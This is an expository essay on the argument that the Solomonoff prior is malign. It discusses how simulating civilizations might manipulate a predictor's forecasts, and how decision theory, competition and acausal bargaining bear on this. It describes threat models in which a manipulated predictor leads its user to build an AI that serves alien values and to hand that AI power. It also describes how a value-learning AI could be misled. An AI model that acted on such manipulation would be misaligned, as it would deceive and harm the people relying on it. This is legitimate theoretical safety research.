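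Whether a trillion simulations count for much more than one depends on the pointers. If it takes 200 bits to give the address of any planet-sized region, one simulation has a weight of 2^−200 for its location, and a trillion have about 2^−160 between them. But a 150-bit description, such as "the reconstructed planets", may also apply to all the simulations. Picking out one of the trillion then takes another 40 bits, so each has a weight of 2^−190 and together they have 2^−150. If only one simulation fitted the description, it would need no extra bits and would have the same 2^−150 by itself, so the others add almost nothing.

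Wei Dai also considered a user who keeps making observations and never sees any interference. Suppose there are 1,000 simulations for each real user, and at each of 100 decisions the simulators interfere in a tenth of the simulations they haven't yet touched. Fewer than 0.03 untouched simulations per real user would then remain. But the simulators can stop a simulation soon after interfering and use the same hardware to start another from an untouched copy. The number of untouched simulations per real user then stays at 1,000, so the user gets no reassurance from having seen no interference.

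Wyeth replied that a program must also specify when the interference occurs. Fewer than 2^(k+1) moments have descriptions of at most k bits, so moments that are easy to specify become rarer as time passes, and the user should eventually stop expecting interference at a typical moment. But this protection grows slowly. After a million days, or about 2,700 years, a typical day still takes only about 20 bits to specify. A moment of great historical importance might take far fewer, and the simulators want to interfere at such moments.

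Adversaria needs simple physics, computing power and inhabitants who care about other universes. It also needs to produce life fairly quickly, because a pointer to a very late time may be long. Predictoria must be computable, and its user must be able to reason about Adversaria. Wyeth finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument but guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice.

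### What the simulators need to believe

Events in a simulation in Adversaria have no causal effect on the real Predictoria. A simulated user might give the simulators everything they ask for, but the simulators would gain only a small part of a simulation they already control. To benefit in the real Predictoria, they need some connection between their simulations and what the real user predicts.

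A causal connection exists if the real user's machine is running Adversaria's program. A simulated camera is then one more output channel, and the earlier spending condition applies, with c now including the resources needed to run the simulations. A CDT civilization that was certain no such machine was running its program would have no reason to build copies of the user to influence the original.

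The oracle in Matolcsi's story infers from general considerations that simulators are common, without running any civilization. It would infer this whatever any particular civilization did. Simulators connected to the user only through this kind of reasoning need EDT, FDT or UDT, like any civilization that a user reasons about without running it.

EDT is the least dependable of these. Simulating a user reveals what the user has concluded, and an EDT civilization that already knows that conclusion has no reason to influence it. Unless it had committed beforehand, for instance by building a machine that delivers the rewards automatically, it would stop the simulation as soon as the oracle answered. A competent oracle could foresee this and would not expect the President's approval.

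A user could therefore have good reason to believe in simulations without believing in manipulation. Matolcsi suggests that advanced civilizations might simulate younger ones to learn how young civilizations think while developing powerful technology. A CDT civilization could do this for the knowledge. It would have no reason to reward concessions to aliens, and interfering might spoil the results. If most civilizations follow CDT and doubt that any predictor is running them, the oracle may correctly infer that it is probably in a simulation and still mispredict what it will observe next.

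### Whether a user who follows causal decision theory would obey

A commenter on Wyeth's post described the manipulation as a bad trade, in which the simulators offer the user a small share of their universe in return for all of the user's own. A user whose prior gives the simulators too much weight accepts. Wyeth answered that the danger is smaller for a user who follows CDT, because such a user will "pay rent" only to the universe it believes it is in. It makes no acausal trades (bargains between parties who can't affect each other) with universes that it merely considers more real. If the prior is wrong about which universe the user is in, experience should correct it.

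The other participant called it an enormous misconception that CDT agents don't make acausal trades. Distant agents can influence a CDT agent even though it doesn't try to influence them. Suppose a user who follows CDT discovers that the typical alien civilization provably promises to run trillions of simulations of the user and to reward the ones that obey. If the user calculates that 99.9% of its copies are in such simulations, then under CDT it should obey, because obeying will probably cause the reward.

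This correctly describes CDT if the reward is large enough. The user reasons like a CDT agent that takes one box in Newcomb's problem because it might itself be the predictor's simulation. Wyeth did not dispute the calculation, but replied that believing you are in a simulation is different from making an acausal trade. So part of the disagreement is about what to call the user's behaviour.

Wyeth also replied that the civilization doesn't necessarily have a high prior probability, and that it certainly doesn't gain a factor of a trillion by running a trillion simulations instead of one. Wyeth's other reply was that a user can learn as soon as the simulators' promises lead it to expect something that doesn't happen. If every simulator who promises a reward delivers it at once, a real user who obeys and gets nothing can rule out being in one of those simulations. Threats may stay credible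 for longer, because simulators only have to carry them out against a user who disobeys, so an obedient user never tests them.

The other participant objected that the user may learn this lesson too late. The simulators might ask the user to do something irreversible, such as building an AI that shares their goals and giving it all the power. The usual guarantees for Solomonoff prediction don't rule out a false forecast about one irreversible decision, and Wyeth's reply about evidence has the same limit. A user who can begin with small concessions can stop when no reward arrives, so simulators who understand this will ask for everything at once.

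Wyeth's last reply was that anyone who worries that a prior gives simulations too much weight presumably thinks simulations deserve less, and can use a prior that reflects this. This is good advice for someone still choosing a prior, but it doesn't help a user who has already committed to the universal prior and has no independent standard for judging it. The other participant eventually agreed that real AI systems were unlikely to fall for such schemes, because they wouldn't start out as simple Bayesian reasoners with a fixed prior.

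Someone else in the same discussion suspected that malign priors are mainly a problem of bad decision theory. The simulators will only try to exploit a user who would give in, so the user should refuse. This works best against threats. Suppose giving in would lose a real user 10,000 units of value, while each of 999 simulated users will lose 20 if it refuses. A CDT user with a credence of 0.999 that it is in a simulation expects to lose 0.999 × 20 = 19.98 by refusing and 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 by giving in, so it gives in. A UDT user considers how simulators would respond to each policy. If they only simulate users who would give in, they won't simulate a user whose policy is to refuse, and that user loses nothing.

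Another participant objected that an agent needs a model of its situation before any decision theory can recommend an action, and that this model comes from the prior. To the user, a malign hypothesis is just a belief about the world, such as that nearly every available action will be disastrous. The objection holds for a user who sees only the forecast. A user who can work out why the prior produces that forecast may recognize it as a threat, but that user then needs a theory of logical dependence, which FDT's inventors admit they don't have.

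### Comparing what is at stake

A simpler reason for ignoring the simulators also works for a CDT user. Matolcsi thinks the humans' biggest mistake was asking the oracle for probabilities instead of considering expected values. If the crisis is real, the decision affects a large part of the universe for a very long time. If the crisis is in a simulation that takes little compute, the decision affects only the few resources the simulators have set aside for it.

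Suppose the user has a credence of 0.999 that it is in a simulation, where the right choice is worth 1, and a credence of 0.001 that it is in reality, where the right choice is worth 10,000. The simulation contributes 0.999 × 1 = 0.999 to the expected value and reality contributes 0.001 × 10,000 = 10, so reality matters about 10 times as much. The oracle's forecasts don't reflect this difference because they weight the President's approval equally in both places. With the earlier probabilities of approval, war is worth 10 × 0.9 = 9 and a concession is worth 0.999 + 10 × 0.2, or about 3. The user should go to war, even though it is nearly certain that it will see the President disapprove.

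With the same numbers, obeying becomes the better choice for this user only if the reward in each simulation is worth more than 10/0.999, or about 10.01. If there are 999 simulations for every real user, the rewards at that threshold total 10,000, which is what the real user would give up. The simulators can get the user's universe for very little only if the user's prior exaggerates how common they are. If it exaggerates by a factor of 1,000, they need to provide only a thousandth as much.

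Matolcsi concedes that some simulations may be very large, and that simulators might reward a simulated user in their own universe outside the simulation. Matolcsi thinks this could be a fair deal that should influence the user's decision, so a user who accepts it has not necessarily been tricked.

The user's decision theory and how the user assigns self-locating credence can both affect the comparison. Suppose the user assigns equal prior probability to two worlds, one with a single real user and the other with 999 simulated users and no real one. The stakes are again 10,000 for the real user and 1 for each simulated user.

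| User's decision theory | Self-locating credence | Expected stakes in simulations | Expected stakes in reality | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDT | not used | 499.5 | 5,000 | ignore |
| CDT | thirding | 0.999 | 10 | ignore |
| CDT | halving | 0.5 | 5,000 | ignore |
| EDT | halving | 499.5 | 5,000 | ignore |
| EDT | thirding | 998 | 10 | obey |

An EDT thirder counts the simulated users twice, as in the Sleeping Beauty example, so it is much easier to manipulate than the other users. If the stakes in the simulations were a hundred times larger, all the users except the CDT halver would obey.

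### A user that is still learning what it values

In an earlier discussion with Christiano, Kosoy had accepted that real stakes can outweigh a high probability of being in a simulation. Kosoy noted that this reasoning doesn't require UDT, but does require the user to know its own utility function. An AI system meant to learn what people value by observing them doesn't start with that knowledge, and simulators can interfere with its learning.

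In Kosoy's example, the AI infers people's goals from their behaviour, and an alien superintelligence called Mu has a strong incentive to simulate the AI. Mu can lead it to believe that the apparent human is a "muman", a being that pretends to be human but has Mu's values. The AI can't dismiss this possibility by assuming that little is at stake in a simulation, because the stakes depend on the values it is trying to learn. By human values, the real universe might be worth 10,000 and the simulation 1. By Mu's values, it could be the other way round. If the AI assigns a probability of 0.999 to being in the simulation, the simulation contributes 0.999 × 10,000 = 9,990 to the expected value and reality only 0.001.

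One participant replied that Mu can only tamper with the copies it simulates. If every copy follows a policy of acting as though it were real, the simulated copies will learn the wrong values, but the real AI will observe real humans and learn the right ones. The answer was that someone would first have to formally define which hypotheses count as simulations, so that the AI could exclude them. A definition based on physical laws would not exclude a full-scale reconstruction like Wei Dai's, which has the same physics as the real planet and differs only in where it is and who built it. Readers suggested rewarding Matolcsi's oracle only for accuracy in the real universe, but this has a similar problem. Its designers would have to specify which universe that is in terms the oracle could apply from the inside.

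## Competition, bargaining and mutual restraint among civilizations

A civilization that tries to manipulate a Solomonoff predictor will probably have rivals. Other short programs may contain civilizations that have worked out the same strategy but want the predictor's user to do something different. Some civilizations may also rely on such predictors themselves, so they could be victims as well as manipulators.

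### Opposing influences

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* discusses the objection that civilizations' influence should cancel out because they want different things. For any decision, about as many should push the user one way as the other. The civilizations can foresee this, so none would try to influence the user.

Whether the last step works depends on decision theory. Suppose the honest programs have a total weight of 1 and split evenly over the next bit, so the user's forecast of a 1 is 0.5 without interference. Two civilizations each have programs with a total weight of 9. One wants the user to expect a 1, and the other wants a 0. If both write to their output channels, 9.5 of the 19 units of weight support a 1, and the forecast is still 0.5. If only the civilization that wants a 1 writes, the forecast is 9.5/10 = 0.95. If only the other writes, the forecast is 0.5/10 = 0.05.

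Each civilization can therefore raise the probability of its preferred bit by 0.45, whatever the other does. If the predictor runs their programs and writing uses resources worth 0.1, both civilizations will write if they follow CDT. Each ends up with 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, although each would have had 0.5 if neither had written. FDT civilizations that share a decision function compare 0.4 with 0.5 and don't write. EDT civilizations do the same if each takes its own choice as strong evidence about its rival's. The objection is sound for these FDT and EDT civilizations, but CDT rivals will keep spending resources on influence that cancels out.

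Even if the two civilizations' influences cancel each other, the forecast stays distorted. Suppose all the honest programs print a 0 next. With both civilizations writing, the predictor gives a 1 a probability of 9/19, or about 0.47, so a user who should have been certain of a 0 sees nearly a coin toss. In a comment quoted in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wei Dai suggests that a user with many simulators should expect departures from ordinary physics in many directions. Such a user would have a strong reason to work out how these departures are distributed instead of assuming that they cancel.

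The opposing sides may not be evenly matched. Xu points out that weight falls exponentially with a program's length, so one simple universe may have most of the influence over any given version of the prior. A hundred rivals whose programs are each 10 bits longer would together have less than a tenth of its weight. Civilizations with different values also care about different decisions, so few of them may compete over any one decision.

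There may also be regularities in what civilizations want, which Wyeth thinks could make them push in a common direction even if they fail to coordinate. A comment on *Acausal normalcy* suggests one. A being much smaller than its part of the universe probably has to learn, and may well do so through something like reward and punishment, so an interest in increasing happiness and reducing suffering could be very common. This is only a guess, but nobody has given a reason to expect the balance of values and weights that exact cancellation would require.

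### One hundred equal rivals

Xu also considers a case where 100 civilizations have equal influence over every decision and all want different things. Each could try to influence any given decision with a probability of only 1%. Xu estimates that each would then get 1% of the resources at stake in expectation, which could be a good deal if those resources are vast. Xu says the civilizations would keep to this arrangement for the same reasons that motivate FDT.

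To see why causal reasoning isn't enough, suppose that each attempt uses resources worth 5% of the prize, and that civilizations targeting the same decision share control of it equally. If all 100 civilizations independently act 1% of the time, at least one acts on 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, of decisions. They make an average of one attempt per decision between them, so each civilization expects a net gain of (0.634 − 0.05)/100, or about 0.0058, of the prize per decision.

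A civilization that uses causal decision theory takes the restraint of the other 99 as given. If it acted every time, it would expect 0.634 of the prize. Subtracting the 0.05 that each attempt uses up leaves 0.584, a hundred times what it gets by keeping to the arrangement. The others have the same reason to act more often, and all 100 reach an equilibrium when each acts about 20% of the time. About 20 civilizations then compete over each decision, and each of them expects about 5% of the prize. This only offsets what the attempt uses up, so all 100 end up no better off than if the predictor had never existed.

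An FDT civilization that shares its decision function with the others can't choose to act more often than they do, because its output determines how often they all act. This removes the temptation to cheat, but the civilization might not choose 1%. With these numbers, the best shared frequency is about 3%, which gives each civilization about 0.0080 of the prize.

Civilizations can also choose how much to spend, for example by writing to more output channels. Economists often describe such competition with a contest model associated with Gordon Tullock, in which a player's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If a player spends x and the others together spend Y on a prize worth 1, the player's expected payoff is

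x/(x + Y) − x

A causal player holds Y fixed and does best when Y/(x + Y)² = 1. If all n players spend the same amount, Y is (n − 1)x, and each spends (n − 1)/n². With 100 players, each spends 99/10,000 = 0.0099 and wins 1% of the time, for a net gain of 0.01 − 0.0099 = 0.0001. Together they use up 99% of the prize. If they could agree to share it and spend nothing, each would keep 0.01, again a hundred times as much.

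Rivalry is much less wasteful when one civilization has a large advantage. If one of two civilizations has a program 10 bits shorter, the same resources give it 1,024 times as much weight. In equilibrium, each uses resources worth about 0.1% of the prize, and the civilization with the shorter program wins 99.9% of the time. If one simple universe dominates the prior, as Xu suggests, competition will do little to discourage its inhabitants.

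### How much competition protects the user

In the discussion under Christiano's original post, one reader argued that each civilization would gain very little influence, because it would be competing with many others with similarly simple universes and opposing values. It might prefer to use its computing power for something else it wanted, such as simulating happy copies of itself.

Christiano answered this objection by arguing that if so many civilizations are manipulating the prior that a newcomer can gain very little influence, the prior is already malign. If few are doing so, a newcomer can gain a great deal. Competition limits how many civilizations take part, but Christiano expected the numbers to settle at a level where manipulators hold a large majority of the weight.

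A simple model shows when this is true. Let the honest programs have a weight of 1, and let each civilization have a weight of r. Writing uses up a fraction c of what full control of the prediction would be worth, and every civilization wants something different. If m civilizations write, each has a share of r/(1 + mr). Others keep joining until this share falls to c, at which point the honest programs have a share of

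1/(1 + mr) = c/r

If r is 1 and c is 0.01, 99 civilizations write and the honest programs keep 1% of the weight. If r is 0.02 with the same c, 50 civilizations write and the honest programs keep half. If r is smaller than c, nobody writes. Christiano's reply is therefore correct if a civilization acting alone could gain much more than it gives up. A civilization that needs only a tiny fraction of its resources can easily meet this condition. With c at 10^−10, writing could be worthwhile even if the civilization's program were 33 bits longer than the honest one.

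Some of the competing civilizations may be harmless, and their weight in the model would favor accurate predictions. Christiano expected a fraction of civilizations to keep making accurate predictions indefinitely. Xu speculates that, for unimportant decisions, the best programs might contain civilizations that simply want to predict well, though these might still prefer the user's universe to become more predictable.

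Xu also describes how influence might build up over time. A civilization that takes over a user's universe can use it to manipulate the prior further and reach more users. However, programs in the conquered universe are longer, so they add little to the civilization's weight. Xu leaves open whether the cumulative effect would be strong or amount to nothing.

### Bargains between civilizations that never meet

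Civilizations have a reason to bargain because the contest wastes resources. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that civilizations competing mainly with one another would reach agreements early in their history. They would commit only enough resources to dominate the prediction together, and would use their influence to serve a compromise between their values. Christiano described his confidence in acausal coordination as a minority view.

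Such a bargain would save the civilizations resources without making the user any safer. The user would face one coalition instead of a hundred rivals, and no disagreement among its members would blur its false forecasts.

Oesterheld argues that all distant agents with the same decision algorithm should compromise by adopting a single goal, a weighted sum of their utility functions, with weights chosen so that each gains equally from the compromise. In one example, an agent cares only about reducing suffering, and very little suffering remains in its part of the multiverse. It could reduce suffering a little more and gain 1 unit by its own values, or build a happy and interesting society, which other agents elsewhere would value at 100. If those agents face similar choices and reason in the same way, they all do much better by serving one another's values.

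In the contest model without a bargain, the civilization with the 10-bit advantage keeps 0.998 of the prize after its spending, and its rival keeps about a millionth. A bargain saves the remaining 0.002, which they would otherwise spend competing. If they split this saving equally, the simpler civilization gets 1,024/1,025 of the prize and its rival gets 1/1,025, equal to their shares of the weight. Simple universes would therefore dominate a coalition as thoroughly as they would the contest.

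Bargaining could also defeat a user who chooses the universal computer based on fine details of history. This defence is meant to make each civilization lose interest in the user's decision, but Xu notes that it assumes the civilizations can't coordinate acausally. A coalition wouldn't need to know which member the prior would favour, because any member that turned out to have influence would use it for the shared goal.

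The user might also benefit from a bargain. Xu mentions Christiano's idea that humanity, in desperation, could use the Solomonoff prior to construct a utility function that would control the entire future. Civilizations in simple universes would have a strong incentive to interfere, so the utility function would probably represent one of their universes. But if acausal trade works, Xu thinks the function might include some fraction of human values.

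Reaching a bargain may be hard, however. Wyeth doubts that such civilizations could easily reason about each other, since they live in computable universes and have no access to the universal prior. The finite proofs in *Acausal normalcy* may help more between rival civilizations than between a civilization and its user, because all the rivals want to avoid waste. But the rivals would still have to settle on the same division of the prize, and each could have a different idea of what is fair.

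Causal civilizations have the more basic problem that even if they all worked out the ideal bargain, each would have a reason to break it, because its spending would not affect whether the others kept to it. Like a causal user who obeys its simulators, a causal civilization might keep a bargain if it thought a rival was simulating it as a test. But the rival would have to simulate a whole civilization, and if the rival also followed CDT, it would see no benefit in trying to influence the original, which it can't causally affect.

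### Civilizations that are also users

Non-causal reasoning helps rivals to manipulate the user with fewer resources, but it may also give them a reason not to manipulate anyone. nostalgebraist argued that if everyone lives in some program and uses the universal prior to work out which one, the manipulators and their victims are the same beings. A civilization that writes lies to its output channels then uses resources to help create a multiverse where beings like itself get deceived. If all civilizations recognize this, none of them will write such lies.

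Xu points out that nobody would gain by manipulating a prior that nobody used. This point relies on a similar symmetry. How humans reason is evidence about how other civilizations reason, so if humans refuse to use the prior, others probably will too.

Some invented payoffs show where the theories part ways. Two civilizations both rely on the prior, and each can manipulate the other. Manipulating brings an expected gain of 3, which already allows for the chance of failure, and uses up resources worth 1. Being the victim means a loss of 5. The payoffs to one civilization are then:

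| | The other abstains | The other manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 0 | −5 |
| Manipulate | 3 − 1 = 2 | 3 − 1 − 5 = −3 |

A CDT civilization manipulates, because manipulating is better by 2 whatever the other civilization does. If both follow CDT, both get −3. An FDT civilization whose counterpart has exactly the same decision function can only get 0 by abstaining or −3 by manipulating, so it abstains. A UDT civilization also abstains. An EDT civilization abstains if its choice is strong enough evidence about the other's, but not if it has already found out what the other will do.

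The two civilizations must reason alike but want different things, because if they also had the same values, neither would gain anything by deceiving the other. Oesterheld argues that agents with different goals can still go through the same reasoning when they decide whether to cooperate.

The conclusion also requires manipulation to do more harm than good overall. If the gain were 10 instead of 3, two manipulators would each get 10 − 1 − 5 = 4, and FDT would recommend that both manipulate. The gain could be that large if each civilization valued some feature of the other's universe far more than the other did. A bargain to exchange those features would normally be better for both than mutual deception, but they might not be able to arrange one.

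A civilization that doesn't rely on the prior can't lose anything in this way. Its payoff is 2 for manipulating and 0 for abstaining, so FDT recommends manipulation, as CDT does. Non-causal reasoning therefore favours restraint only if widespread manipulation would harm the civilization itself.

In between, a civilization may be unsure whether its counterpart's choice will match its own. Let s be the probability that it will, and suppose that otherwise the counterpart's behaviour has nothing to do with the civilization's choice. Manipulating instead of abstaining then changes the expected payoff by

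3 − 1 − 5s = 2 − 5s

so an FDT civilization abstains once s exceeds 0.4. For an EDT civilization, s is the amount by which its own manipulation would raise its estimate of the chance that the other manipulates. If that estimate is 0.7 when it manipulates and 0.2 when it abstains, s is 0.5, so it abstains.

It is hard to say how large s should be. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, an introduction to evidential cooperation between distant agents, starts with an agent in a prisoner's dilemma with a near-copy that differs only in the colour of its shoes. If the agent cooperates, it can be highly confident that the copy will too. That confidence falls as the two become less alike. The introduction also treats this influence as a feature of particular decisions rather than of agents as a whole. Two civilizations could therefore agree about the prisoner's dilemma and still reach unrelated conclusions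 about whether to manipulate a predictor.

nostalgebraist and Xu describe different kinds of peace. In Xu's version everyone is too worried to use the prior. In nostalgebraist's version everyone can use it without any safeguards, because they have all chosen not to manipulate it. A commenter had suggested that victims are users who naively follow CDT, and that users with a better decision theory would filter out suspicious universes. nostalgebraist replied that a theory like FDT makes the filtering unnecessary, because the same reasoning that stops a civilization from manipulating others tells it that others won't manipulate it.

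nostalgebraist's version is better for everyone if it lasts, because users still get the benefit of the predictions. It is also more fragile. Suppose an honest prediction is worth 1 to a user and a manipulated one means a loss of 5. Trusting the prior is then worthwhile only if the chance of manipulation is below 1/6. A user who filters has less to fear, but also less reason for restraint. If the filter works perfectly, the user can't become a victim, and FDT recommends manipulating anyone who has no filter.

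### What breaks the symmetry

The argument for restraint assumes that most possible manipulators are also possible victims. Charlie Steiner, in a comment on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, complained that nobody had tried to count how many short programs contain civilizations that might manipulate the prior, and how many contain people who use it to make decisions. Steiner noted that users need universes that allow enormous computations, so the same programs might contain both groups.

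Suppose instead that 1,000 civilizations could manipulate the prior and only 10 of them rely on it. Manipulation doesn't harm the other 990, so they manipulate. If each civilization is equally likely to be the one that deceives a given victim, the 10 can prevent only about 1% of the manipulation by abstaining (s ≈ 0.01). Manipulating is then worth 2 − 0.05 = 1.95 more to them than abstaining, so they will manipulate too, even if they all share a decision function. With these payoffs, a civilization that relies on the prior will abstain only if more than 40% of the manipulation it faces would come from others who decide as it does.

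Unequal computing power is one reason the two groups might not overlap. A civilization with limited resources may never be able to run anything close to a Solomonoff predictor, so it is in no danger from one. Another may have so much computing power that it can use a close approximation as soon as someone there discovers the idea. Xu says the symmetry could fail in this second case, because the civilization might start making decisions with the prior before anyone there realized it was malign.

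This also covers users who never consider the problem. They make no choice about manipulation, so a civilization has no reason to expect them to match its restraint. The commenter who debated nostalgebraist imagined large parts of reality full of powerful but naive agents, perhaps because whatever process created them never taught them good decision theory. The commenter thought a worthwhile victim would have to be important enough to affect events on a large scale and clever enough to realize it might be in a simulation, but not clever enough to ignore blackmail.

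Manipulators can look for victims who reason differently from them. In the comments on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, one reader suggested that a user who asks the predictor directly for the design of a safe superintelligence is probably not very sophisticated. A civilization might need far fewer resources to take over that user's world than a careful user's. The civilization can thus infer something about how its chosen victim reasons, and the easiest victims are likely to be those whose decisions least resemble its own.

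Some people may extend the case for restraint to civilizations that have nothing to fear from manipulation of the prior. Oesterheld argues that an agent should help distant agents who can't help it in return, because its choice may be linked to the choices of other agents who can help it but whom it can't help. A civilization that doesn't rely on the prior might therefore abstain from manipulating it because it might be vulnerable to others in a different way.

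UDT can reach the same result by evaluating the policy before the civilization knows its position. Suppose the civilization had an equal chance of being a manipulator with nothing to lose or a user who can't manipulate anyone. A general policy of manipulation is then worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−5) = −1.5, and abstaining is worth 0. FDT, under Yudkowsky and Soares's equation, gives the same answer if the civilization's prior includes both positions. Restraint therefore depends on how much uncertainty about its position the civilization's prior leaves. It also requires the civilization to care about losses it would have suffered as a user, even though it might have had quite different values then.

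A third asymmetry arises because some universes are simpler than others. A reader of Wyeth's post observed that people tend to define their prior with a universal computer that looks simple in their own physics, and that some of the universes this computer favours may still be simpler than their own. The inhabitants of a simpler universe may therefore have a lot of weight in the user's predictor, even though the user's civilization has hardly any weight in a predictor built in that universe.

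Suppose three universes form a chain, and each civilization can manipulate only the one in the next more complex universe. If every civilization that can manipulate does so, the simplest gets 2, the middle one gets −3 and the most complex gets −5. The average is −2, so a civilization that didn't know its place in the chain would prefer that everybody abstained. The middle civilization would prefer this too if its choice matched that of the simplest. But the simplest civilization loses nothing by manipulating. If Xu is right that the simplest civilizations may hold most of the influence over any fixed version of the prior, the civilizations with the least reason to abstain can also do the most damage.

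Xu describes the case for a malign prior as closer to an existence claim than to a claim about all civilizations, because it needs only one sufficiently simple universe whose inhabitants want to influence the user. If 100 such civilizations each had an independent 90% chance of abstaining, the chance that all of them would abstain is about 1 in 38,000. If they all shared a decision function, that chance would be 90%. The user's safety therefore depends on how closely the civilizations' decisions are linked as well as on how persuasive each finds the argument for abstaining.

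The simplest civilization may not know that it is the simplest. To find out, the inhabitants in Christiano's story, whose physics fits in a Turing machine with 22 states, would have to show that no smaller machine contains a civilization able to influence them. They might never be sure, because no general method can determine what every program eventually does. If they rely on a prior themselves and face the payoffs above, they should still abstain when they think there is more than a 40% chance that a simpler civilization both could manipulate them and will make the same choice they do.

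## How far doubts about decision theory weaken the malignity claim

A civilization that can manipulate a predictor may still decide not to. It may follow CDT and doubt that any machine is running it, or follow FDT and expect to lose more as a victim than it would gain as a manipulator. Either way, its program stays in the universal prior but does not work against the user. Weights in the prior are powers of two, so bits are a natural unit for measuring the protection these refusals give.

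### Refusals measured in bits

Let f be the fraction, by weight, of capable civilizations that attempt the manipulation. A capable civilization is one that could control an output channel and match the user's data if it chose to. The manipulators' total weight is log₂(1/f) bits lower than it would be if all capable civilizations tried. The reduction is 1 bit if f is 50%, about 7 bits if f is 1%, and about 10 bits if f is 0.1%.

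Whether 10 bits is a lot depends on how large an advantage the civilizations had to begin with. Suppose that capable civilizations together have 2^g times the weight of the honest program that reads the user's camera. The odds of manipulated to honest weight are then

f × 2^g

In the exchange with Cohen, Christiano illustrated g by taking the physics as fixed and considering all the ways of adding an output rule. Christiano supposed that a fraction 2^−1000 of these rules read off one particular camera, while 2^−600 read off the highest-energy events in the universe, which an advanced civilization could control. The difference is 400 bits. Christiano called the first figure arbitrary and put a "maybe" before the second, so neither is an estimate, and nobody in the debate has derived better figures.

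If g were 400, doubts about decision theory would hardly matter. Even with f at 1/1000, the odds would be 2^390 (about 10^117) to 1 in favour of the manipulators. At the same f, the odds would be about even if g were 10, and 1,000 to 1 in favour of the honest program if g were 0.

A civilization loses some of its advantage by targeting many predictions. Dividing its efforts equally among a trillion predictions gives each a trillionth of its weight, which would reduce a 400-bit advantage by 40 bits, to 360. Cohen thought the reduction was far larger, because the civilization also has to single out the user's camera before it can imitate the data. Cohen therefore proposed leaving the camera out of both sides of the comparison. Christiano replied that the civilization can find important predictors by looking through its simulations, and that the only relevant loss is the logarithm of the number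 of predictions it wants to influence. Christiano seems right about this, because searching a simulation for a camera takes computing time but doesn't lengthen the program. This doesn't show that the remaining advantage is close to 400 bits.

The participants' other views imply very different values of g. By Cohen's estimates, the civilizations are 31 bits behind their best rival even if all of them try, so the manipulation argument has already failed and doubts about decision theory only make the odds longer. Wyeth, whose view is in between, doubts that a civilization's universe would drastically outweigh the alternatives even if it met every requirement. If g were 5, a civilization's refusal would matter a great deal, because the odds would be even once f fell to about 3%. Decision theory therefore affects the conclusion most if the programs are close in length.

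In the comment that Wyeth quotes, Wei Dai grants that some civilizations may be unwilling or unable to run simulations, but argues that the others can each run enough to more than make up for them. A trillion simulations would outweigh a loss of 10 bits if each had as much weight as the real planet, but they would not in the earlier example of the reconstructed planets, because there a trillion together had little more weight than one.

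### One willing civilization

Xu remarks that malignity is closer to an existence claim than to a claim about all civilizations, and that the universe in question only has to be simple relative to the other programs that predict equally well. With g at 400, the manipulators match the honest program even if f is as low as 2^−400, or about 4 × 10^−121. Refusals would protect the user only if they were unanimous to within that margin. If one very simple civilization held nearly all the capable weight and refused, a willing civilization could take its place even if its program were 400 bits longer, which is about 50 characters of text.

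If the advantage is small, the existence of a willing civilization proves much less. If g is 10 and the only willing civilization holds a millionth of the capable weight, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the honest program. So Xu's remark is a good reason to dismiss doubts about most civilizations only for someone who already believes the advantage is large.

The existence claim also depends on how the user consults the prior, because a single exception makes no difference to a user who reasons only about general trends.

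### Chance in place of choice

Cohen complained that Christiano answered each difficulty by accepting a penalty of a few bits. If a rational civilization seemed unlikely to guess at an output rule, or to devote itself to the project, Christiano would allow that it might do so anyway with a small probability. Each concession looked minor. When Cohen put them together, though, the argument seemed to depend little or not at all on the inhabitants pursuing their goals, because chance had replaced that pursuit at every step.

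Cohen's example is a choice between two slot machines. One always pays 0.9, and the other is equally likely to pay 1 or 0. An agent that tossed a coin to guess what the second machine would pay, then acted as if the guess were certain, would choose that machine half the time and average 0.7. A sensible agent always takes the 0.9. It would be a mistake to assign a 1-bit penalty to the agent choosing the second machine, as if half of all sensible agents did so.

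The complaint is strong if every civilization faces the same choice and has a decisive reason to refuse. Only civilizations that reasoned badly would then manipulate the predictor, and they might make up less than one in a thousand. The complaint is weaker if civilizations differ in their values and resources, because f can then be well below 1 without any civilization acting at random.

Christiano also used the accounting in bits against the sceptics. If civilizations have an advantage of X bits, they need to act in only a fraction 2^−X of possible worlds to match the honest program, so a sceptic has to explain why they would refuse to do even that. This is hard to explain if the civilizations judge a policy by its results across all those worlds, but easy if they follow CDT, because randomizing can't make a poor investment worthwhile for a CDT civilization.

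### Variation and convergence

A figure such as 1/1000 could mean that civilizations vary and one in a thousand by weight manipulates predictors. It could also mean that all advanced civilizations reach the same conclusion about whether to do so, and an outside observer gives a probability of 1/1000 to that conclusion being yes. The observer can subtract 10 bits only in the first case. In the second case, f is either 0 or 1, and the observer doesn't know which.

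The table shows how much of the user's forecast the observer should expect the manipulators to control in each situation.

| Advantage g | Civilizations vary, one in 1,000 manipulates | All agree, with a 1/1000 chance that they manipulate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 10 bits | 51% | 0.1% |
| 400 bits | almost 100% | 0.1% |

A large advantage g can make the prior malign even if only some civilizations choose to manipulate the predictor, but it has no effect if they all refuse. If advanced civilizations all make the same choice, an observer's doubt about decision theory therefore carries over almost in full to the claim that the prior is malign. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that they all settle on manipulation should think there is about a 20% chance that the prior is malign, whether g is 10 or 400.

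Cohen noticed the same pattern in how manipulators choose targets. If they could cover only 1% of the important predictors and all picked the same ones, a given user would have a 99% chance of escaping manipulation. If they picked independently, about 1% of them would target each user's predictor, giving that user only 7 bits of protection.

An observer may also be unsure whether civilizations converge. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they converge, and a 20% chance that they manipulate if they do. If they vary instead, one in a thousand manipulates, which is enough to make the prior malign when g is 400. The probability that the prior is malign is then 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6. Certainty that a converged community would refuse to manipulate lowers this only to 0.5. When the advantage is large, the risk is therefore at least the probability that civilizations vary.

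These civilizations might converge on the same decision theory because the subject doesn't depend on local physics and they have had an immense time to study it. They might also correct their values. Wyeth suspects that caring about acausal influence over a multiverse of mathematical universes is a philosophical mistake, though *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* defers the argument for this. If it is a mistake and all sufficiently careful thinkers discover it, most of the oldest and most capable civilizations would lose interest in users in other universes.

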